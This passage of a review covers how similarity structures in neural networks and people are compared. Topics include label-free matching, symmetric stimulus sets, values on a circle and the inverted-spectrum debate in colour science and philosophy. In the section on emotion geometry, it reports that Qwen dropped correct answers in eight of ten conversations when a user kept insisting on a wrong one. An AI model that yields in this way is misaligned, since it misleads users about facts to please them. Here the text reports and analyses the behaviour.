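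Here people and the model agree more on the structure than on particular characters, the reverse of the usual pattern for figurative language. But the test was harder for the model, because people rated characters they knew from whole stories, while the model received only the characters' lines. It missed Little John's warmth, for example, because he speaks bluntly. Geng and colleagues also point out that a matching structure does not show that the model uses it.

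Similar success at a task can also hide differences in detail. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models rate 766 words from spoken stories on ten aspects of meaning. They used the ratings to predict how closely the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of the storyteller. Human and model ratings predicted this comparably well overall, but the structures behind them differed, most strongly for animacy, emotion and social meaning. As in the study of figurative language, the models' structures came from their ratings.

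### The same structure with different behaviour

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, looked for the opposite case, in which models share a structure but behave differently. Jeong measured how the models represent 21 emotions, using their activations for short passages that described someone feeling each one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had similar structures, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which is about average for the five established model families in the study.

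Qwen and Llama behaved very differently. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten conversations and Llama did so in two. Qwen also scored lower at following formatting instructions, with 0.61 against Llama's 0.85. Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour arises later in the network, where the models use the shared representation.

The readout could produce such a difference, but the study doesn't show that it did. The behavioural tests concerned facts and formatting, and whether a model defends a fact need not depend on its representation of emotions. The two models may instead differ in how they represent something else, such as their own certainty or what the user wants. A correlation of 0.81 also allows for some differences in how the models represent emotions. A better test would compare models that share a structure for emotions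 but give opposite answers to questions about emotions.

### Intervening on activations

Changing an activation and watching the output can show whether the readout uses a feature. Suppose our first network had a third feature with a readout weight of 0, and its value was 5 for Q and 0 for P and R. This feature would put Q far from both P and R without changing any output. Setting it to zero would also leave every output the same, which would show that the readout ignores it. Setting the first feature to zero changes Q's output from 1 to 0 in both the original network and the rescaled one, so that feature contributes equally to the outputs of both networks, although it dominates the distances in only one.

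Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) intervened on the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a closed curve. The model's output probabilities are arranged similarly, because it gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the neighbouring days. The researchers measured distances between the activations along the curve and in a straight line, and correlated each set with distances along the corresponding curve of outputs.

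| Answers | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Most of the studies in earlier sections compare activations by straight-line distance or by the angle between them. In the cases of months and ages, a matrix of straight-line distances would have poorly predicted how the outputs differ, even though the activations and outputs are closely related.

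These correlations alone don't show that the curve affects the answers, so Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with a series of 50 points leading from one answer to another. When the points followed the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. When they followed a straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any single day. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and these traced the curve.

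This is good evidence that the arrangement of the activations shapes the answers, at least at the layer tested, layer 28 of 32. That layer is close to the output, where we would expect activations and answers to be closely linked. The straight-line results also show that interventions can put a network into states it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

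Schiekiera and colleagues suggest a similar test of a model's stated similarity judgments, in which researchers alter or remove particular activations and check whether the model's choices change as predicted. For example, we could move the activation for "wolf" closer to the one for "horse". If the model then chose "horse" more often as a word related to "wolf", that would be evidence that its similarity judgments depend on the distance between the two activations. If its choices stayed the same, a difference between that distance and people's judgments might not affect the model's answers.

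## Symmetric stimulus sets and symmetric embedding spaces

Matching two structures without labels works only if one pairing fits better than all the others. An exact symmetry prevents this, as it did for the square of four colours. Careful experimenters are especially likely to create such a symmetry, because they usually space hues, orientations or musical tones evenly to cover them fairly.

### Nine hues on a ring

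The main example in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* is a set of nine saturated hues from a brain-imaging dataset published in 2025. HSV, a standard way of describing colours, arranges them in a cylinder. Hue is the angle round the axis, saturation is the distance from the axis, and value (roughly, brightness) is the height. The nine hues have the same saturation and value and are 40 degrees apart, so they form an evenly spaced ring.

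Turning the ring by 40 degrees moves every hue to its neighbour's place and leaves all 36 distances unchanged. The ring has nine rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and nine reflections, so 18 pairings have a mismatch of zero. Only one of them is right. In 300 repetitions, Xu and Kanan's solver always returned one of the 18. Choosing among them at random would displace hues by an average of 0.64 of the longest distance in the set, and the solver did hardly better than that even with 64 times as many restarts. With nine irregularly placed points and the same noise, it succeeded even with the fewest restarts.

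Xu and Kanan wanted a check that would expose such a design before anyone collected data. For a rearrangement σ of the items, they define

cost(σ) = √( Σ (D(i, j) − D(σ(i), σ(j)))² / Σ D(i, j)² ),

which is zero for an exact symmetry. An obvious check is to find the cheapest rearrangement that moves anything at all. Under LAB, this costs 0.0794 for the nine hues and 0.0025 for the 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used. The 93 colours therefore look much riskier, although they supported a successful match. The low figure comes from harmless swaps between near-identical shades.

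The "catastrophic cost" excludes such swaps. It is the lowest cost of any rearrangement that renames at least half the items, where an item counts as renamed if it moves by more than a quarter of the longest distance in the set. On the ring, even a one-step rotation moves each hue by about 0.35 of the longest distance, so it renames all nine.

| Stimulus set | Catastrophic cost |
|---|---|
| Nine saturated hues | 0 |
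| Twelve orientations | 0 |
| Twelve directions of motion | 0 |
| Twelve tones within an octave | 0 |
| A 5 × 5 grid of stimuli | 0 |
| 200 objects from THINGS | 0.224 |
| The 93 colours | 0.33 |

Finding a rearrangement with no mismatch in distances proves that the set is symmetric, but a higher mismatch is only an upper bound on the lowest possible mismatch, because nobody can try every rearrangement of 200 objects. Xu and Kanan give the example of the 12 corners of an icosahedron. Swapping each corner with the opposite one preserves every distance, but a random search through the 479 million possible rearrangements would be very unlikely to find that swap. The THINGS objects could also have an undiscovered symmetry, though their irregularity makes an exact one unlikely.

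Whether the catastrophic cost is zero also depends on the geometry. For the nine hues, it is 0 under HSV, 0.159 under LAB, and 0.040 under a third model based on the eye's opponent colour signals. Experimenters rarely know in advance which geometry fits the people or networks they will test, so Xu and Kanan recommend calculating the cost under every plausible geometry and designing the stimulus set for the one with the lowest cost. Adding hues to the ring didn't raise the cost under HSV, which stayed at zero from 6 hues to 72. Varying the saturation and brightness of nine colours with the same hue spacing raised it to around 0.2.

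### Why people's ratings still matched

With enough restarts, the solver recovered the whole pairing from people's ratings of the same nine hues. HSV does not describe how people judge colours. They treat hues unevenly, which gave the ratings an irregularity that the design lacked. A rotation that adds at most 0.003 to the mismatch under HSV adds 0.26 in the human ratings.

The safety margin was smaller than 0.26, however, because the catastrophic cost of the human ratings is only 0.085. The lowest-cost large rearrangement is therefore presumably not a rotation but perhaps a reflection. Noisier data might not reveal a difference as small as 0.085. Xu and Kanan also analysed brain scans of 35 people judging the nine hues. In hV4, a visual area that responds to colour, the best correlation any model could reach was about 0.22, compared with 0.89 for the ratings. Xu and Kanan could not tell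 whether people's scans lacked a common fine structure or were too noisy to show one.

### Changing only the colours

To see whether the choice of colours affects matching in networks, Xu and Kanan took 93 representations (a number unrelated to the 93 colours) from the layers of 12 vision models. They divided the units of each representation into two halves, built a dissimilarity matrix from each half and matched the two matrices. Both halves come from the same layer, so the correct pairing matches every colour with itself. The test used four sets of nine colours.

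| Nine colours | Average displacement | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|
| The evenly spaced ring | 0.415 | 75.3% |
| A random set of varied colours | 0.164 | 15.1% |
| A set chosen for its high catastrophic cost | 0.034 | 2.2% |

The fourth set, chosen to distinguish the three colour geometries, did about as well as the random one. So colours that distinguish these geometries well are not especially good for identifying a pairing.

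Switching to the best stimulus set turned 68 of the 93 representations from catastrophic failures into acceptable matches, and none went from acceptable to catastrophic. The models, layers, solver and number of colours stayed the same, and Xu and Kanan chose the set from the colour geometries alone, without looking at any network. This is strong evidence that the stimuli caused most of the failures.

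None of the representations had an exact symmetry. Their median catastrophic cost on the ring was 0.123 and the lowest was 0.029, so most of the failures came from near-symmetries. But the cost does not predict failure precisely. People's ratings had a cost of 0.085 and matched, while most representations had a higher cost and did not. Failure probably depends on the cost relative to how much the two matrices differ, and the two halves of a network may differ considerably.

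The ring also made the networks look very different from one another. The median distance between two representations, measured as one minus the rank correlation of their dissimilarity matrices, was 0.555 on the ring and 0.101 on the best set. Much of the distance on the ring probably came from instability within each representation, since three quarters of them failed to match even themselves there. Someone using only the ring might therefore have overstated how much vision models differ in how they represent colour.

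With twelve striped patterns at evenly spaced orientations, 51.6% of the matches failed catastrophically. Shifting the orientations slightly off even spacing raised the catastrophic cost in 92 of 93 representations but did not clearly improve the matching. A thoroughly uneven set reduced the catastrophic failure rate to 19.4%. Xu and Kanan suspect that a narrow set of prompts or photographs could cause similar problems when comparing features between models, but they have not tested this.

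### Exact symmetry is rare in natural data

Syrota and colleagues proved that a match is unique exactly when the data break every symmetry, and that almost any distribution does so. Xu and Kanan's warning is still needed because this result concerns the distribution that data come from, whereas Xu and Kanan study particular sets of items that an experimenter has chosen.

Another of Syrota and colleagues' theorems helps connect symmetric stimulus sets to symmetric embedding spaces. If the data are spread uniformly over a sphere and two models represent the same randomly drawn points without noise, the distances among those points almost certainly identify the correct pairing, even though every rotation of the sphere is a symmetry of the distribution. The same holds for hues on a circle. Nine hues drawn at random have 36 different distances between them, while nine evenly spaced hues have only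 four, each occurring nine times. If the models instead represent different random samples from the sphere, no method can identify the rotation between them.

Exact symmetry is common in neatly designed experiments but rare elsewhere. However, the theorem for shared items assumes that both models assign exactly the same distances, and real measurements never match exactly. The random set of nine colours had no exact symmetry, yet 15.1% of the representations still failed on it.

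Syrota and colleagues found a near-symmetry in natural data when they trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and tried to match pairs of networks using separate samples of faces. Of 35 attempts, seven failed with their own method and ten with entropic GW alone. In every failed attempt, the match paired 87% to 99% of test faces with their mirror images and at most 11% with themselves. A face and its mirror image are about equally likely to appear in the collection, and flipping every photograph leaves the distances between photographs unchanged.

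Within one network, the nearest flipped photograph was the same face for only 10% to 12% of faces, so the errors did not arise simply because each face resembled its own mirror image. The whole space had a nearly perfect reflection, and the GW objective was almost the same for that reflection as for the correct match. It ranged from 0.0103 to 0.0108 in the failed attempts and from 0.0104 to 0.0106 in the successful ones, so picking the lowest value would not reliably have avoided the error. For the same reason, if one network had really represented each face as the other represented its mirror image, similarity structure would have shown almost no sign of it.

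### Training that removes the landmarks

Some training methods push representations towards symmetry even when the data have none. Contrastive training brings representations of related inputs together and pushes other representations apart. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) proves that, as the number of inputs to push apart grows without limit, contrastive training favours representations spread evenly over a sphere. LeJEPA pushes representations towards a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

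Syrota and colleagues warn that this undermines label-free matching. Such training can give two models the same distances, which makes a match possible. But it does so by making the distribution even, which removes the irregularities that would show how to rotate one space onto the other.

The warning applies fully only to a perfectly even distribution, and the representations in trained networks can be far from even. Mini-vec2vec found nearly correct rotations between text models by matching 20 clusters, which points spread evenly over a sphere would not have. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* makes the distinction precise for whitened representations, which have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations between directions. Rotation changes none of these statistics, so they cannot identify it. But if the points form clusters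 of different sizes, rotation moves the clusters, and their positions may reveal it.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) raises a more basic problem with that work's main theorem, which assumes that training determines each network's representation up to a rotation. The paper shows that this assumption fails if the two views in each training pair always come from exactly the same state of the world and each view fully determines that state. The objective then accepts any whitened function of the state, so two networks can train perfectly and have representations that are not related by any rotation. Real captions describe only part of a scene, so the theorem's assumptions don't hold for the experiments. The experiments are still evidence that some views produce better agreement than others, but the theorem does not explain that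 agreement.

### A distance that both models share

Two models may also assign different distances to the same pair of data points. In the previous section, one network placed P and Q 1 apart and another placed them 10 apart. Moving from P to Q changed the output by 1 in both networks, so the distances are equal when measured by the change in output.

Syrota and colleagues use this idea for networks that compress an image into a short code and then decode it. They measure the distance between two codes by how much the decoded image changes along a path between them. Mathematicians call this a pullback distance. If two networks describe the same images accurately, this distance is the same in both, however much either one stretches its space of codes.

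They tested it on pairs of networks trained to follow different distributions of codes. For each pair, they learned a translation from samples with no images in common, then checked whether each of 10,000 test images landed closest to its true counterpart.

| | Handwritten digits | Items of clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the networks' straight-line distances | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Correlation between their decoded distances | 0.98 | 0.97 |
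| Correct image closest, using straight-line distances | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Correct image closest, using decoded distances | 95.5% | 87.1% |

The choice of distance thus made the difference between near-total failure and success. But the method requires a decoder for each model and codes with the same number of dimensions, and computing the distances for CelebA took about 810 GPU hours per model.

A shared distance is also a poor tool for finding hidden divergence. If it is the same by construction for any two accurate models of the same data, it cannot show that one of them places dogs much nearer to wolves than the other does. Ignoring such distortions helps Syrota and colleagues because they want to translate between models. Straight-line distances between activations may be more informative for detecting the distortions, even though they include differences that don't affect the output.

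### Breaking ties with features or known pairs

Demetci, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Isometric Ties and Introducing Priors in Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, analyse the method, mentioned earlier, that matches pixels as well as images. It minimises

α × (GW mismatch) + (1 − α) × (feature mismatch),

where α lies between 0 and 1. The feature mismatch compares the raw values in two tables of data, after pairing the rows (the items) and the columns (the features).

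Distances alone tend to confuse 6 with 2, as described earlier, and features alone tend to confuse 3 with 5, because rearranging the pixels in the top half of a 3 nearly gives a 5. Combining the two terms, with α at 0.5, made both errors less common. The researchers also matched two kinds of measurement from the same cells. GW sometimes swapped whole clusters of cell types that contained similar numbers of cells, and the combined method did so less often.

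Demetci and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the feature term reduces the infinitely many rotations and reflections that preserve distances to a finite number. Reordering the features still incurs no penalty. Flipping a photograph from left to right only reorders its pixels, so the method could still match a collection of faces to their mirror images. To prevent this, someone would have to specify which pixels correspond, or at least which side is the left.

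Known pairs of items can also break ties. If one k-dimensional space is a rotation or reflection of another about a common centre, k known pairs fix the alignment, as long as they lie in independent directions from the centre. Li works out which transformations remain possible with fewer pairs. In three dimensions, one pair leaves the rotations about an axis and some reflections, two pairs leave a single reflection, and three leave no ambiguity. The directions must be independent, which is why knowing the partners of A and B was enough for the square, but knowing those of A and C, which lie on one line through the centre, was not. With noise, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many.

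If there is one known pair too few to fix the alignment, a reflection remains possible, and it can be an inversion. A space of 768 dimensions could in principle need 768 known pairs if nothing in the distribution helped. For most real data, clusters and other irregularities rule out most matches, and a few pairs might be enough to choose between the remaining ones, which fit almost equally well. For the CelebA networks, the remaining matches would be one that sends faces to themselves and one that sends them to their mirror images.

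### Symmetry and labelled comparison

Knowing every label does not remove the effects of symmetry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth used a four-neuron model to show that turning all the neurons' preferred directions changes the similarity structure without making the model any worse at its task. They proved that the structure stays the same only if the turn rotates or reflects the activations. The turn generally doesn't do this for simple neurons that respond only to directions near their preferred one.

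More neurons can reduce the problem. If each neuron responds to half the circle and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the greatest change in the similarity of two directions is

(2/n) tan(π/n),

or 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and about 0.02 for 16. But the change stays large if neurons respond to narrower ranges as their number grows. Training can also undo the benefit of extra neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually settled on only four directions, which then drifted round the circle and changed the similarity structure as they went.

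The same effect appeared in networks trained on images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. In each network, the neurons' preferred angles covered the circle fairly evenly, but from a different starting angle. The starting angle was almost uncorrelated with how well the network reproduced the images (correlation 0.03). But the further apart two networks' starting angles were, the less similar the networks appeared under centred kernel alignment, another labelled comparison (correlation −0.91).

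An investigator could therefore mistake a difference in starting angle for a meaningful difference in representation. Label-free matching might avoid this error if the stimuli covered the whole circle, because it could pair each angle in one network with a shifted angle in the other. The shift itself would then be hard to identify. In an ideal network with 15 evenly spaced neurons, shifting every angle by 24 degrees swaps the neurons' roles without changing the distances, so at least 15 shifts would fit equally well.

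The starting angle matters for any task that does not treat all angles alike, such as reading, where an upside-down 6 means something different from an upright one. The similarity structures of three standard vision models also changed when the researchers shifted the angles, but these models learned to recognise ordinary photographs, most of which are upright. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth caution that this test does not show that the shifted representations would work equally well.

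### Human values on a circle

Symmetry could also complicate comparisons of human values, which psychologists often arrange on a circle. In Schwartz's theory of basic human values, neighbouring values have compatible goals and opposite ones conflict. The theory's ten values fall into four groups. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, lies opposite self-transcendence (concern for others).

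Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, compared this structure in people and in seven language models. They told each model to imagine being a person who greatly valued, say, power, and then gave it a 40-item questionnaire about all ten values. They calculated the correlation between each pair of values across many simulated people and used multidimensional scaling to turn these correlations into a two-dimensional map. They then rotated and scaled the map to fit one made from human data. The fit was between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect, depending on the model and the mix of simulated people.

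This comparison used labels, because the fit measured how close the model's "power" lies to people's "power". *Steering Geometry* (2026) also uses labels. It compares directions in language models' activations with Schwartz's theory, and finds that compatible values have similar directions while conflicting ones do not.

Matching values without labels would be harder. Ten values evenly spaced around a circle would have 20 perfect pairings, ten by rotation and ten by reflection. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) places 19 values at equal angles to help a program detect values in text, which gives 38 perfect pairings. As a control, it puts the values in a random order around the circle to test whether the order matters. A rotated circle would not work as a control because the distances between values would be the same as in the original.

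People's values are probably less regular. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes the ten values as a "quasi-circumplex", or approximate circle. The irregularities may be enough to identify each value, as they were for people's ratings of the nine hues, or noise may hide them. Anyone matching values without labels should therefore first measure how closely the human data match themselves under every rotation and reflection. We infer this from the work on symmetry, since none of these studies of values tests for symmetry.

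If the four broader groups of values were evenly spaced, they would form a square like the one with four colours. A half-turn would then swap openness with conservation and self-enhancement with self-transcendence, but every compatibility and conflict would stay the same. A model with its values reversed in this way would therefore have exactly the same structure as humans.

Behaviour could provide a reference point outside the similarity structure. Yehudai and colleagues also measured how values relate to political opinions, helping and charitable giving. Simulated people who prized conservation or self-enhancement agreed more with conservative political statements than those who prized openness or self-transcendence. Responses to these statements would reveal a half-turn, which would reverse this pattern, but not a reflection that exchanged conservation with self-enhancement and openness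 with self-transcendence, because the two values in each pair relate to political opinion in the same direction. Ruling out that reflection would require a behaviour that relates differently to conservation and self-enhancement, and charitable giving may be one.

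## Colour space, inverted experience and what structure leaves open

The psychologist Stephen Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, uses colour science to ask whether human colour experience has a symmetry that could hide an inversion. Nobody can have another person's experiences, but researchers know a lot about how people compare colours, and each fact about those comparisons rules out some ways two people's experiences could differ unnoticed.

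### From the colour circle to three inversions

The most literal inverted spectrum is a rainbow turned upside down. One person sees red at the top and violet at the bottom, and another sees the reverse, though both have learned to call the top band "red". On Newton's colour circle, which joins the two ends of the spectrum through purple, this inversion is a reflection about the diameter through 550 nanometres, the middle of the visible range. The second person sees a ripe tomato the way others see purple things, and a lemon the way others see cyan things.

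The reversed person still says that red is more like orange than like green. Red, orange and green things look purple, blue and chartreuse (a yellowish green) to them, and purple is more like blue than like chartreuse. If each hue has an angle θ on the circle, a rotation replaces θ with θ + β, and a reflection replaces it with 2α − θ, where α is the angle of the mirror line. Both keep the gap between any two hues the same size. Since α and β can take any value, an even circle has infinitely many inversions that leave all similarity judgments unchanged.

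People can also say which colours a shade seems to contain. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but one shade of red looks purely red. Nobody describes it as a mixture of orange and purple, although it lies between them on the colour circle. Yellow, green and blue have pure shades too, and colour scientists call these four pure shades the unique hues. A rainbow-reversed person would find the pure shades among the colours that other people call orange, purple, cyan and chartreuse, so asking which colours look pure would expose the reversal.

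An inversion can now go undetected only if it maps every unique hue to a unique hue. If hues are evenly spaced around a circle, the four unique hues form a square. Seven of the square's eight symmetries move at least some hues, and each of these seven is an inversion that would pass tests of both similarity and composition.

The hue circle leaves out lightness. Vivid yellows are much lighter than vivid blues, so someone whose yellows looked like other people's blues would say that blue is the lighter colour. The difference would stay hidden only if lightness were reversed too, so that white and black also swapped appearances.

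Suppose vivid yellow has a lightness of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, vivid blue has 2, and vivid red and green have 5. A quarter-turn that sends red to yellow would have to change a lightness of 5 to 8, but 5 stays 5 whether the scale is kept or reversed. This rules out both quarter-turns and the two reflections that exchange red or green with yellow or blue, leaving four transformations. In the table, x is a colour's position between green and red, y between blue and yellow, and z between black and white, with zero in the middle of each.

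| Transformation | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | x | y | z |
| Red with green | −x | y | z |
| Blue with yellow, black with white | x | −y | −z |
| All three pairs | −x | −y | −z |

Applying any of the three inversions twice restores the original arrangement, and applying two different ones gives the third, so the three inversions form a group together with the transformation that leaves every colour unchanged. Palmer describes the inversions as only approximate symmetries of human colour space, and considers swapping red and green by far the most plausible.

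A dissimilarity matrix does not record which hues look pure or which of two colours is lighter, and Palmer's argument uses both. The matrix can still reflect the link between hue and lightness if the items include black and white, since vivid yellow is closer to white and vivid blue is closer to black.

### Colour categories and uneven spacing

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay reported in 1969 that a small set of basic colour terms recurs across languages. English has 11 of them. Kay and Chad McDaniel later analysed 16 such terms as combinations of six primary categories: red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Orange, for example, is where red and yellow overlap. Some languages also have one word for everything red or yellow.

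If these categories reflect the structure of colour experience, a perfectly hidden inversion would have to turn each basic category into another. The table applies the three inversions to some of the categories Palmer lists.

| Category | Red with green | Blue with yellow, black with white | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (red and yellow) | Yellow-green: no basic term | Purple | Blue-green: no basic term |
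| Purple (red and blue) | Blue-green: no basic term | Orange | Yellow-green: no basic term |
| Pink (white and red) | Light green: no basic term | Dark red: no basic term | Dark green: no basic term |
| Brown (black and yellow) | Brown | Light blue: a basic term in Russian | Light blue: a basic term in Russian |
| Warm (red or yellow) | Green or yellow: no basic term | Red or blue: no basic term | Cool (green or blue) |

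Pink alone breaks all three. Someone with red and green exchanged should find it odd that English has a basic word for light red but none for light green. Palmer doubts the oddness would be easy to detect, because a lifetime of using the usual words might make them seem natural. The words may also have little to do with experience, since a language could have a word for pink simply because its speakers often needed to mention pink things.

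Uneven spacing is better evidence because it does not depend on vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colour samples, therefore spaces red, yellow, green, blue and purple equally round a circle. There are two steps from blue to red, through purple, but only one between red and yellow, yellow and green, or green and blue. Three inversions would each change this spacing. Exchanging red with green would put the two-step gap between blue and green, exchanging blue with yellow would put it between yellow and red, and making both exchanges would put it between yellow and green.

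Another standard system, the Natural Color System, places each hue according to how much of each unique hue it seems to contain. The four unique hues are equally spaced around its hue circle, so the circle has the symmetries that Munsell's lacks. Whether colour space is symmetric therefore depends on which judgments we use to build it.

A 2025 study by Kawakita and colleagues used similarity ratings, without colour labels, to match colours between groups with typical colour vision. Most colours were matched with themselves or with similar shades. If exchanging red with green hardly changed people's ratings, reds would often have been matched with greens. Averaged human ratings are thus irregular enough to rule out all three inversions as exact symmetries, although one person's noisy ratings might not rule them out.

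### Pseudonormal vision

The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in 1996 that people whose experiences of red and green are swapped may actually exist. Her argument starts from the cones, the light-sensitive cells the eye uses for colour vision. L cones normally contain a pigment that responds best to long wavelengths, and M cones one that responds best to medium wavelengths. The visual system distinguishes red from green by the difference between the responses of these two kinds of cone.

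One form of red-green colour blindness occurs when a gene puts the M pigment in both kinds of cone, and another occurs when a gene puts the L pigment in both. Someone who inherited both genes would have the two pigments swapped. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical light that excites the L pigment by 0.8 and the M pigment by 0.3.

| Inherited variant | Pigment in L cones | Pigment in M cones | L-cone signal minus M-cone signal |
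|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | L | M | 0.5 |
| M pigment in both | M | M | 0 |
| L pigment in both | L | L | 0 |
| Both variants | M | L | −0.5 |

A person with both variants could distinguish red from green as well as anyone, but their red-green signal would have the opposite sign. Nida-Rümelin calls this pseudonormal vision. Palmer argues that such people should exist and that, since nobody has found one, the inversion must be impossible or very hard to detect from behaviour.

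But if there were no such people, nobody would have found any either. The argument also depends on the brain treating a cone as an L cone whatever pigment it contains. If the brain instead learns to group cones by the signals they send, it would group the exchanged cones by their pigments, and the person would have ordinary colour vision.

Similarity ratings might detect pseudonormal vision, depending on where the unevenness of colour space arises. If it comes entirely from the pigments, changing the sign of every red-green signal leaves the distances between signals unchanged, so the ratings would not reveal the inversion. If later processing treats positive and negative signals differently, a pseudonormal person's reds would occupy roughly the positions of other people's greens. With enough ratings from that person, label-free matching might then pair those reds with other people's greens.

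### The isomorphism constraint

All the inversions so far assume that two people have the same set of experiences, attached to different things. Palmer argues that behaviour cannot establish that the two sets are the same. One person's colours might all be less vivid than another's. Counting the shades each could distinguish would not reveal this if the first person were also more sensitive to small differences in experience. Or the two people's experiences might have nothing in common except the relations among them. In the most extreme case, one of them would be a "color zombie", who processes information about wavelengths without experiencing any colour.

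An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence between two sets that preserves the relations within them. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a set to itself. Palmer's isomorphism constraint is the conjecture that behaviour specifies experience "to the level of isomorphism and not beyond". We can discover that someone's red is more like orange than like green, but not what any of the three is like for that person.

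Palmer compares this with mathematics, in which axioms fix the relations among objects but not what the objects are. In three-dimensional projective geometry, one can swap points and planes in any theorem and the result is still true. A completely irregular colour space would therefore rule out rearrangements of one set of experiences, but it would not answer Locke's question, because someone could still have a different set with the same relations.

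The constraint's positive half, that behaviour can reveal structure up to isomorphism, is also less secure than it looks. For example, the outputs of the rescaled network described earlier did not determine even the relations among its representations. Palmer writes that people whom behavioural tests put in different classes certainly have different colour experiences. That seems too strong in general, since two people with the same experiences might judge or report them differently. The claim is more convincing for colour blindness, because we know that the cones differ.

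Palmer also considers whether biology could overcome the constraint. Comparing two people's brains would reveal many differences, but we would not know which affected experience. Comparing one person before and after a change might work better. Palmer imagines a drug, "invertacillin", that swaps the pigments in the L and M cones without affecting memory or the use of colour words. Someone who took it would presumably report that blood now looked green and grass looked red.

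If the drug had the same effect on everyone, researchers could look for people who already had the pigments exchanged and infer that their reds and greens were the reverse of other people's. This inference assumes that differences in experience come from biological differences, and that researchers have accounted for every relevant one. Palmer thinks the chances of accounting for them all are vanishingly small. Even if researchers did, the reports would show that red and green had changed places for someone, but not what either colour was like for that person.

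### Contingent asymmetries and relations beyond colour

In a 1999 reply to Palmer, the philosopher Ned Block argued that the irregularities of human colour space matter less than they seem, because they are contingent. People might be unwilling to name light green because of a quirk of the human genome, and other people, perhaps genetically engineered, could have much the same visual experience without the quirk. If an undetectable inversion is possible for them, the philosophical problem remains even if such an inversion is impossible for us.

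Block argues against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Functionalism would be false if two creatures, human or not, could have states that played exactly the same roles while their experiences differed. Sydney Shoemaker had earlier suggested a simpler case, a person who sees only black, white and grey. Reversing that scale seems like a change that no one could detect.

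According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon deny that such cases are possible, because they hold that every possible space of qualities is asymmetrical. Geometry alone cannot support this claim, since four points arranged in a square are symmetrical. The claim has to rest on what it takes for something to be a quality of experience.

Another reply in the commentary was that a colour experience depends on relations to things other than colours. Many people call red warm and blue cool. Wittgenstein imagined someone who woke up to find red and blue exchanged and remarked how cold the glowing coals looked. If warmth is part of what red is like, exchanging red with blue would disturb more than the relations among colours. But people may have learned to associate red with fire, in which case someone inverted from birth would have learned to associate fire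 with a different experience.

Adding relations can remove symmetries, as the fifth item did for the square. The isomorphism constraint still applies, because a different set of experiences might stand in all the added relations too. Ruling that out requires an argument that experiences have no nature apart from their relations.

### Structuralism about experience

Structuralists about experience argue that what makes an experience one of orange is that it is about equally similar to red and yellow, less similar to blue, and so on through all the colours. They point out that people can often tell two very similar blues apart side by side but not one after the other, which suggests that people perceive differences between shades better than they identify any single shade. But this is evidence about how people recognise colours, and an experience could have a nature of its own that people cannot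 identify from memory.

Symmetry is awkward for structuralism. Each corner of a square is at distances 1, 1 and √2 from the others. If a colour were nothing but its pattern of distances, four colours arranged like this would all be the same colour. A structuralist can reply that they are four colours because each is some distance from the others. But any description in terms of distances that fits one corner fits them all, so a structuralist should say that two people who differ only by a half-turn of the square do not differ in experience.

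Shoemaker and Block tried to show that there would be a difference, with an argument in four steps:

1. One person's colours could be inverted overnight, and the person would notice.
2. The person could relearn the colour words while still remembering how things used to look.
3. The person could then forget how things used to look, which would leave behaviour just as it was before the inversion.
4. If that is possible, someone could have been inverted in the same way from birth.

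The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others doubt the middle steps of the argument. Someone who uses colour words spontaneously, and seems to remember that everything once looked different, might be misremembering. After the amnesia, the person thinks nothing is wrong, and may be right. A structuralist can also accept the overnight change, because it alters the relations between today's experiences and remembered ones. The argument seems to assume that a difference remains once those memories have gone, which is the point in dispute.

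Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, which is a more cautious position than structuralism. Even the claim of necessity assumes that ratings follow experience closely enough for a difference in ratings to indicate a difference in experience. Allen states the hypothesis behind the research more strongly: people whose colour experiences have the same overall structure have identical experiences. Allen also quotes *New Scientist*, which called the study the strongest evidence yet that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. Allen's objection applies to these stronger readings.

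According to the introduction to Allen's essay, someone who sees red differently must also see every other colour differently, even if the structure stays the same. This is true of a rotation of the colour circle, which moves every hue, but not of every inversion. Exchanging red with green leaves pure blue, pure yellow and the greys unchanged.

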